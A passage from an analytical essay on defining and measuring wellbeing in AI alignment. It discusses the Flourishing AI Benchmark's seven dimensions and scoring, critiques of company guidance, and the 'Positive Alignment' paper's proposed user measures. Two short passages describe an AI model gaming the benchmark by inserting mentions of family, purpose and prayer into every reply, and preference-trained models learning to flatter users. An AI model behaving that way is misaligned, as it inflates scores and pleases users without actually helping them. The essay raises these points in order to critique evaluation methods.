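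Mowshowitz, an American blogger who writes about AI, thinks the new version is broadly similar to the old one. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is open to this criticism, because nearly everyone would want a warning before sending it, whatever they think wellbeing is. A harder example would be a user who enjoys an AI companion every evening, would probably regret the friendships it has replaced, and doesn't want to discuss it.

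#### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) goes further than either company by scoring models. Its benchmark, created for the technology company Gloo, covers character and virtue, close relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, health, financial stability, and faith.

This looks like an objective list. Most of it comes from the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who chose his original five domains because nearly everyone desires them and because people value them as ends. The first reason resembles Reichlin's test of desirability, and it leaves open whether people want these things because they are good or they are good because people want them. The two additions, financial stability and faith, fit the definition of wellbeing less well. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that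 financial stability is not an end in itself. They added faith after research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, linked it to flourishing in other areas, though VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing and not as one of its main components.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have fixed answers, and many of these questions come from existing exams, so part of a model's score for "meaning" comes from multiple-choice questions about philosophy. The rest ask for advice on realistic situations, and other AI models grade the replies while playing experts in each field. A reply to a financial question that mentions talking to one's family can also earn a score for relationships. A reply that uselessly defers or doesn't answer gets the same minimum score as a harmful one.

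The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions, which multiplies the scores and takes the seventh root:

S = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7)

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero, as in a strict hybrid theory. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models tested, with 72 out of 100. It scored 88 for finances and only 43 for faith. An ordinary average would have given it 73, so the method made little difference. If its faith score had been 5, the ordinary average would have been 68 and the geometric mean only 53.

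The choice of list mattered more. Without the faith dimension, o3 would have scored 78, six points higher. A list theorist who thinks faith benefits people only through friendship and a sense of purpose would regard that difference as an error in the benchmark.

The benchmark scores answers, so its results don't show that anyone's life went better. A model could learn to raise its score by mentioning family, purpose and prayer in every reply about pensions, without helping any user. This wouldn't be wireheading as defined for people, because the benchmark doesn't intervene on anyone. But a developer who trained a model to maximise the score would be treating a sign of good advice as if it were the user's wellbeing.

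#### Measuring what happens to users

*Positive Alignment* describes hedonism, desire theories, objective-list theories and perfectionism, but declines to choose among them. It relies on a form of the practical-convergence argument, in which developing virtues helps people achieve meaningful goals, which brings them satisfaction and happiness, so an AI system should support the whole cycle. It also criticises current evaluations for relying mostly on answers to single questions, and proposes following users over time.

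The same paper describes how the cycle can break. Users may prefer flattery to truth, or quick answers to real understanding, and a model trained on their preferences will learn to supply them. Ordinary software can therefore create a gap between what people choose and what they would want on reflection, even without an electrode.

The proposed measures include changes in mood and loneliness, and growth in autonomy, skill and resilience. For quicker feedback, researchers could check whether users move from impulsive desires to reflective ones. Each measure suits some theories better than others, and an intervention could improve any one of them without increasing wellbeing as a rival theory defines it.

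| Measure | Theory it suits best | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Hedonism | The electrode raises it and removes everything else |
| Satisfaction with life overall | Global desire theory | People could learn to want only what they already have |
| Reduced loneliness | Hedonism, since it records a feeling | Simulated friends could reduce it as well as real ones |
| More reflective desires | Informed-desire theory | An editor could supply the conclusions that people reach on reflection |
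| Greater skill | Objective-list theory | People could master skills they neither want nor enjoy |

Using several measures makes such failures easier to notice. If mood rises while skill and friendship decline, developers at least know that something has changed, even if a hedonist wouldn't call it a failure. But when the measures conflict, developers again have to decide how much weight to give each one.

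*Positive Alignment* also recommends counting it as a success when a system helps someone finish a task and teaches them to do it alone. Today, a hedonist, a desire theorist and a list theorist could all support this, because skills help people earn a living and get what they want. In Bostrom's solved world, nobody would need the skill. A list theorist who values achievement could still want the system to teach it, but a hedonist's support would depend first on whether the pupil enjoyed the lessons.
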